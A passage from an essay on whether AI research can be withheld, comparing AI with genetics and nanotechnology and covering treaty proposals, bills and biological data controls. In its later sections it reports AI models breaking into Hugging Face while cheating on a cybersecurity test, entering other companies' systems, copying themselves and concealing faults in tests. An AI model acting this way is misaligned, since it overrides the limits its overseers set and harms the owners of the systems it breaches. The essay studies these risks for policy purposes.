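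The usual objection is that a country that stops will be overtaken. Scher and colleagues largely agree. They estimated that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries alone would gain perhaps a couple of years, so they conclude that the halt has to be worldwide. Whether governments would agree to that depends on whether they think the winner could control superintelligence. If not, it resembles mirror life, and every country has a reason to stop. If so, it resembles the atomic bomb. President Trump holds the second view. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he said in September 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

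Critics also fear the surveillance such a treaty would need, as Postrel and Stock did when they read Joy. Scher and colleagues answer that an unregulated race is worse, because it might leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. That reply will persuade only readers who expect superintelligence soon, because others will see the treaty as a definite loss of freedom in return for protection from a danger that may never come.

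Another objection is that society can adapt by building defences, as it has with other technologies. The draft's reply is that some weapons may be too cheap and too hard to stop for this to work, and that even where defence wins in the end, attackers may be ahead for a time. The second point supports delay, though not necessarily the decades of delay that the draft allows.

The draft is already becoming outdated. It was based on the judgment in 2025 that running existing models would not do much to advance forbidden research, so inspectors could concentrate on training. Since then, models have begun to make discoveries without human help, as Anthropic's did with 3-SAT. A state could now break the research ban by running models it already has, and inspectors cannot learn much about that by interviewing scientists.

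### Bills and summits

National politicians have taken up the idea but define superintelligence more broadly. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill they unveiled in September 2026, defines it as AI that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could disempower humanity. Read literally, the first part of that definition may already cover models on sale, whereas Scher and colleagues meant AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. The bill would create a federal department to monitor advanced models throughout their development. Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years, and the government could dissolve their companies.

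A British bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, would forbid AI systems that can overpower or evade human authorities in ways that seriously damage national security. It would also introduce monitoring and restrictions for the steps leading to such systems, and create new criminal offences. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that bills like this one, introduced by an individual member of parliament, very rarely become law.

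That September the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies also made public commitments on slowing down, which experts assessed in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the industry, still opposed a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. He replied that no other industry gets to set safety limits according to its own tolerance for risk. The only halt that companies are reported to have made is the much narrower one on cryptographic research, which the American government requested.

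The United States and China agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). In November their presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Neither agreement limits research. The talks have not yet produced a rule, while the Biological Weapons Convention had a clear one but no way to check that countries followed it.

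### How unusual is restraint?

Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, thinks people underestimate how often societies have held back. His essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) argues that states and companies have delayed or abandoned many promising technologies that people at the time considered inevitable. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases but cautions that many need further study. A technology that was too expensive or did not work may look in hindsight like one that people chose to give up. The list helps counter the claim that restraint never happens, but it cannot yet show how often people have given up something that worked and that they wanted.

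Almost all scientists held back from making gene-edited babies, even though the technology worked, the method was public, and many clinics could have tried it. In 2018 He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. The limit was easier to enforce than most because a scientist who wanted credit for the first edited baby had to reveal it.

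Four features help explain why restraint held in some fields and failed in others:

| | Who could do the work | Money at stake | Visibility | Agreement about the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Several governments | Little | Poor, because the work resembles vaccine research | Broad, but not on whether the weapons were useful |
| Gene-splicing, 1974 | A few dozen laboratories | Almost none yet | Good in a small academic field | Uncertain, but leaders agreed to wait |
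| Mirror life | Nobody yet | Some, in mirror drugs | Fair, because it needs rare skills and materials | Nearly complete among experts |
| Superintelligence | A few companies, mostly American and Chinese | Enormous | Good for large data centres, poor for ideas | Deeply divided |

The biggest difference between AI and the other three cases is money. Berg's colleagues gave up a few months of experiments, and Nixon gave up weapons his generals did not much want. An AI company that stopped would give up its main business, and its investors and government might object. The small number of leading companies should make an agreement easier to reach, but biological weapons also had few leading developers, and one of them cheated and kept the work going for two decades.

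Agreement about the danger may matter even more than money. Biologists turned against mirror life without a treaty or a police force because they agreed it was dangerous, and several gave up their own projects. AI researchers still disagree about whether the danger is real. A disaster might settle the argument, as Joy predicted to Reiss in 2003, but mirror life suggests that a well-argued warning can sometimes persuade a field before anyone is able to make the dangerous thing.

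## Where does the comparison with genetics and nanotechnology fail?

Joy grouped genetics, nanotechnology and robotics together because he thought that their products could all copy themselves and that knowledge alone would be enough to make them. Biology fits this description best. AI fits it badly while a company is developing a model and much better once the weights are public, so the record of the other fields is only a partial guide to AI.

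People who borrow rules from a neighbouring field often bring its assumptions with them. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of a researcher who published a flaw in master-key locks in 2003. He came from computer security, where publishing flaws is normal, and locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. Shevlane and Dafoe advise AI researchers to compare their work with several fields, and to look for features of their work that none of those fields share.

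| Feature | Genetics, and nanotechnology as Joy imagined it | AI | Withholding AI, compared with what Joy's critics predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-replication | Copies grow from materials around them | Files copy freely, but each running copy needs a chip | As hard, once weights are public |
| Inputs | Knowledge and a modest laboratory | Billions of dollars to develop, a gaming computer to run | Easier at first, harder every year |
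| What people publish | A recipe | Part of a recipe (a paper) or the finished tool (weights) | Easier before release |
| Actors | Thousands of laboratories | A few companies at the frontier | Easier, for some months |
| Generality | Dangerous details are often separable | One model serves medicine and attack | Harder for downloads, easier for hosted models |
| Rediscovery | By people | Increasingly by AI | Harder |
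| Defence | Slow | Fast for software, slow for bodies | More useful, if defenders hear first |
| Source of danger | Users and accidents | Also the system itself | Solves less of the problem |

### Copying

Joy had worked on computer networks for 25 years and knew that programs could multiply out of control on them. He called this a nuisance that at worst disabled a machine or took down a network. Copying in the physical world frightened him. Today's AI is software, so by his reasoning its copying is mostly a nuisance. But he wrote before programs could work out for themselves how to break into other people's computers, and AI agents can now copy themselves in tests, according to Edge Briefing AI.

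A copied AI model does nothing until a computer runs it, whereas a virus gets what it needs to replicate from its host. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped for AI chips through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million agents at once if they used the best models. If one agent's copies doubled every day, they would fill that memory in less than four weeks and then have to stop multiplying. Long before that, they would be taking chips from owners who would notice. The limit is looser for efficient open models, because the same memory could run billions of copies.

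Self-replication matters less to the question of withholding research than Joy thought, because people copy published weights on purpose. Pacotti's example of the DVD program applies here with little change.

### The cost of making a model and the cost of running one

Making a frontier model takes a lot of money as well as knowledge, so Joy's claim that knowledge alone would be enough is wrong in this case. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the record cost of a training run, which had reached hundreds of millions of dollars by July 2026, about ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. A company's total spending is far larger. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025, according to reporting cited by Epoch AI. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure, which presumably includes serving customers. A typical one-gigawatt data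 centre costs $38 billion up front.

In an earlier study of several models, Epoch AI put energy at 2 to 6 percent of development costs, hardware at roughly half to two-thirds, and research staff at most of the rest. The scarce inputs are therefore chips and skilled people. Nobody can train a frontier model in a basement, so the inspectors Postrel imagined would not need to search every one. A developer that keeps its weights secret need not worry much that a lone enthusiast will rebuild the model that year, so withholding is easier than Postrel and Max More predicted.

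But most of the money goes on finding out what works. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, only about a tenth of it on the final training runs of models it released. The rest went on experiments, synthetic training data and other research. A rival that already knew which ideas worked could skip many of the experiments. In the extreme case, it would spend about $500 million instead of $5 billion.

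Keeping a method secret can therefore cost a rival company or state a great deal of money, though Joy's extreme individuals could not afford even the final run. There is little evidence that followers save this much. Final runs took about 23 percent of such spending at the Chinese company MiniMax, which fits the idea that followers experiment less. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. At Z.ai, another Chinese follower, the share was only 12 percent. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the matter.

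Running a finished model costs far less than training one. According to Epoch AI, by August 2025 a graphics card costing under $2,500 could run a model no more than a year behind the best. Joy's premise is nearly true of someone who has the weights, a computer and the patience to learn how to use them.

Falling costs then lower the barrier on both sides. According to Epoch AI, the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. An attack that needs $10,000 of computing today would cost about $1,100 next year at the slower rate and $11 at the faster one.

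Training gets cheaper too. If better methods keep cutting the computing needed by a factor of three a year, as Scher and colleagues assumed, a run that costs $400 million today would cost $44 million after two years and about $5 million after four, even if chips never got cheaper. Many companies and some universities could pay $5 million, which is roughly what the computing for GPT-3 cost in 2020, according to an estimate that Shevlane cites.

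The most advanced models remain expensive to build because leading developers have increased the computing they use for training about fivefold a year. But as Toner points out, any fixed level of ability soon becomes cheap to reach, so a company can stay ahead of its imitators indefinitely and still fail to contain a particular danger. Joy's critics were wrong about who could build the newest model, but they become more right each year about older models, as more people can afford to build them.

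### Recipes and finished tools

A virus's genome is a recipe for making it, while a paper on a training method is usually only part of the recipe for a model. Model weights are the finished tool. Publishing them online is closer to distributing a live virus than to printing its sequence, because someone who downloads the weights can use them without going through a supplier.

AI researchers have not usually seen it that way. In Shevlane's account, new models left the laboratory with a kind of "diplomatic immunity" because other scientists judged them as research results. A reviewer would ask whether the model performed as well as its makers claimed and whether they had cited the right papers.

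A developer that publishes only the paper gives away less than the biologists who published the 1918 genome, from which an expert could rebuild the virus. This makes AI easier to withhold than Pacotti expected. The size of the files helps a little as well. Stored compactly, the 1918 genome takes up about three kilobytes. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, some 300 million times as much. Anyone can email the genome in a second, while a terabyte leaving a company's network may attract attention. (It also fits on a drive that an employee can put in a pocket.)

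### One model for every purpose

Kurzweil and Joy could ask for the insight about the 1918 virus to be published without its genome because the two were easy to tell apart. Nobody can divide a model's weights this way. As Shevlane explains, an editor can remove the dangerous facts from a document, but a model has no separate part that causes the harm, so the same weights that help a chemist look for a drug may help someone else look for a poison.

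When Microsoft published DialoGPT, a chatbot prone to offensive replies, it released most of the system but left out the code that let users retrieve the replies. Users couldn't get anything out of the model without that code, but those who found a substitute online had full use of it. Shevlane concluded that "there exists no sweet spot" where users know enough to do good with a model but not enough to do harm.

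Sometimes the same change makes a system both better and more dangerous. Researchers who want face recognition to work equally well for everyone have a reason to include Uyghur faces in the training data. But the Chinese state uses such systems to watch Uyghurs, according to media reports, and Shevlane saw no way to build the distinction between those uses into the model.

Kurzweil predicted that narrow limits would hold with little loss. Published weights are harder to restrict narrowly than he expected, because a developer can't withhold the dangerous uses without also withholding the medical ones. A hosted model, such as Anthropic's Fable, is easier to restrict narrowly than a journal paper, because keeping the weights secret lets the developer limit specific uses.

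### A few companies, with AI researchers

Max More thought that relinquishment would need the agreement of six billion people. The agreement of five companies might be enough to keep a frontier model from the public for a few months. Epoch AI lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI as the companies at the frontier of computing power at the end of 2025, and OpenAI alone had committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026. Biology, by contrast, has thousands of laboratories, and a graduate student in one of them can do important work.

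The small number of leading developers makes withholding research easier than the critics predicted, but only for about as long as their lead lasts. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue, yet their models are only months behind. Epoch AI also estimates that most of the world's AI computing power is outside the leading developers, so a government or a cloud company could start competing without waiting for new chips.

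Governments may extend that time, because they can punish leaks and stop several companies at once, which no company can do to its rivals. When Shevlane studied AI publishing between 2019 and 2021, he found that no state took part in the decisions, unlike in nuclear physics, virology and computer security. He suspected this was because the technology was young. The NSA's role in the secret cryptographic findings of 2026 suggests he was right.

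AI also makes secrets harder to keep because it now does research. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that 25 percent of new mathematics preprints acknowledged the use of AI in August 2026, up from 4 percent in April, and 6 percent credited it with a substantial contribution. At OpenAI, researchers' use of coding agents, measured at customer prices, has recently doubled about once a month. If such tools triple every group's rate of discovery, a secret that would have lasted six months on average before another group discovered it would last two. Pacotti expected secrets to escape through people, but a rival may now be able to discover them without a leak, a spy or even much talent.

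So publishing a capable model can undo other people's secrecy. Anyone who downloads it may be able to use it to find results that other groups are withholding, including in other fields. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that AI systems may increasingly be able to approximate restricted biological tools from public literature and open software.

However, a company that uses its best model only internally may pull further ahead of rivals that lack it, and its discoveries might then stay exclusive for longer. The double discoveries of autumn 2026 suggest that this has not yet happened among the leading companies, although it may be happening between them and everyone else. Overall, Joy's critics thought withholding would fail, and rediscovery probably makes it even harder than they predicted.

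### Software and bodies

Software is the best counterexample to Joy's belief that a defence had to be perfect. The programme that gave trusted partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview had uncovered more than 10,000 serious software flaws, according to The Decoder. Pacotti had argued that secrecy hampers defenders, but this withheld model helped them because its developer let them use it first.

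In polls in June and September 2026, Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos found no detectable increase in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. The second poll came before the troubles of late October, and a survey of individuals would miss many attacks on companies. The polls are still some evidence against the idea that each new model brings immediate disaster.

GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox showed the weakness in this defence, which is that releasing a repair also publishes information about the flaw. Anthropic's researchers gave Mythos Preview 18 recent security patches for Firefox, and the model built working attacks from 8 of them. From 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public, it produced 8 attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. The Decoder quotes the team's conclusion that one person can now turn a month's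 patches into attacks in an afternoon, for a few thousand dollars. Reverse engineering a patch used to be slow, specialised work, which gave users time to install it.

Software is therefore easier to protect than bodies only where people install repairs quickly. An old hospital scanner that nobody can update is almost as hard to protect as a patient. A short period of secrecy does more good than the critics allowed when machines update themselves, but protection against a disease designed with the help of AI still depends on vaccines, which are slow to arrive.

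### AI in biology

Joy's comparison holds best for AI models made for biology. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* notes that rules for chatbots often single out models trained with very large amounts of computing, because the amount of computing predicts fairly well what a chatbot can do. Nobody knows how well it predicts the danger of a biological tool. If a small model can be dangerous, the cost of chips won't stop people from building one.

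RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes an assessment that put 13 of 57 leading tools in its category of high concern. Several of the 13 could, for example, predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. RAND plans to keep such assessments up to date on a public website but give the detailed versions only to trusted governments, since a full public list would be an attention hazard.

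Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) give the most developed defence of the analogy in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*. They argue that computing power and code are already widely available, so data may be one of the best things left to control. In 2000, Joy reasoned in much the same way about information.

Their evidence comes partly from ESM3, a model that designs proteins. It became noticeably worse at tasks involving viruses when its developers left viral proteins out of the training data. The genome model Evo 2, trained without the viruses that infect people, was also poor at predicting how mutations affect those viruses. Some of the same researchers then retrained Evo 2 on sequences from human viruses, and it got better at predicting other human viruses and at picking out variants of the Covid virus that escape immunity. Leaving out data is therefore an obstacle, but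 someone with both the weights and the missing data can partly remove it.

Bloomfield and colleagues would sort biological data into five levels, from 0 to 4. The great majority would be at level 0, with no restrictions. Level 1 would include ordinary sequences of viruses that infect animals and plants. Level 4 would hold data from which a model could learn how to make a potential pandemic virus spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity. Researchers would send their programs to secure computers holding the most sensitive data, and only checked results could leave. The weights of any model trained there on highly hazardous data would also have to stay.

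The levels are named after laboratory biosafety levels but have no other connection to them. In an interview with Lawfare, two of the researchers also discussed genetic privacy rules as a precedent. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that controlling the data would make it safer to publish some models openly, because strangers could not easily retrain them for harm. Their plan would thus reduce the need for secrecy elsewhere.

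The plan's proposers acknowledge that it assumes a model must see data about a dangerous property to learn it. Some models already predict a virus's fitness from sequences alone. If larger ones can infer from public genomes how a virus spreads or evades immunity, restricting the measurements will give much less protection.

General-purpose models add to the risk by replacing experience. Harvard's Belfer Center notes that they can help a novice follow laboratory protocols and solve problems that once took years of practice. This brings Joy's premise closer to being true. Withholding biological data from AI is about as hard as withholding it from people has always been, and the best remaining obstacle is the physical work of obtaining the DNA and growing the virus.

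### Danger from the system itself

Joy feared that robots could displace people even without a terrorist misusing them, a fear that does not apply to a genome. He quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected superior robots to displace people much as mammals from North America had displaced the marsupials of South America. If an AI system can do harm that nobody intended, keeping its weights from the public does not remove the danger, because the developer still has the system on its own computers.

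The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a small example. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reported that its model GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model broke in while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. They used at least three previously unknown flaws. Anthropic then reported that its own models had got into other companies' systems several times during tests, although without using complex flaws. Withholding the stronger model from release did not protect Hugging Face.

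Laboratory leaks are a similar risk in biology, and Ebright objected to reconstructing the 1918 virus for that reason. Better containment would help in both cases, but people who build it for an AI system also have to allow for the system's skill at finding ways around it, which a stored virus doesn't have.

Shevlane and Dafoe briefly discussed unintended harm in an appendix. They suggested fixing the technology itself, and said researchers might delay publication until they had done so. This works for a text generator that swears, but less well for a fault that appears only when a system is running or that the system conceals in tests. Withholding such a system still has some value, because it keeps less careful people from running it. But its developers could still cause harm by running it themselves. Joy's critics had no reason to discuss this limit, because he was asking people not to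 build such things at all.

This divides people who otherwise agree with Joy. In the H5N1 dispute, both sides accepted that the virus was dangerous and argued about whether to publish. AI experts disagree about what the danger is, and Shevlane considered it more uncertain than in any of the other fields. Those who mainly fear what users will do want developers to keep the weights secret, but may not worry much about papers. Those who mainly fear the systems themselves may worry more about papers, because a good idea brings every laboratory closer to building a machine that nobody can control.

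Connor Leahy, who had held back his copy of GPT-2 in 2019, came to think that most of the harm came from publishing the ideas behind the models. He called the publication of OpenAI's papers on GPT-3 and scaling laws "one of the most dangerous things anyone has ever done". The papers on scaling laws measured how a model improves as its developers add data, computing power and weights, so every rival could learn from them that a bigger model would be better. OpenAI delayed these papers but eventually published them, while keeping close control over GPT-3 itself. Shevlane writes that, to such critics, OpenAI resembled the drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlight because that is where he can see. It controlled the model because it could, but published the ideas they considered more harmful.

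The two groups also disagree about secrecy inside companies. Those who fear misuse by strangers think a powerful model is safest in a few well-guarded companies, while those who fear the model itself think an accident would happen inside those companies and that outsiders need to know what is going on there. The Kaczynski passage that troubled Joy in 1998 expressed fear of both the machines and an elite that controlled them. Secrecy does little about the danger from the machines and may make control by an elite more likely. Relinquishment would have dealt with both dangers, so people who could agree with Joy's essay may disagree with each other when a company proposes only to keep its model secret.
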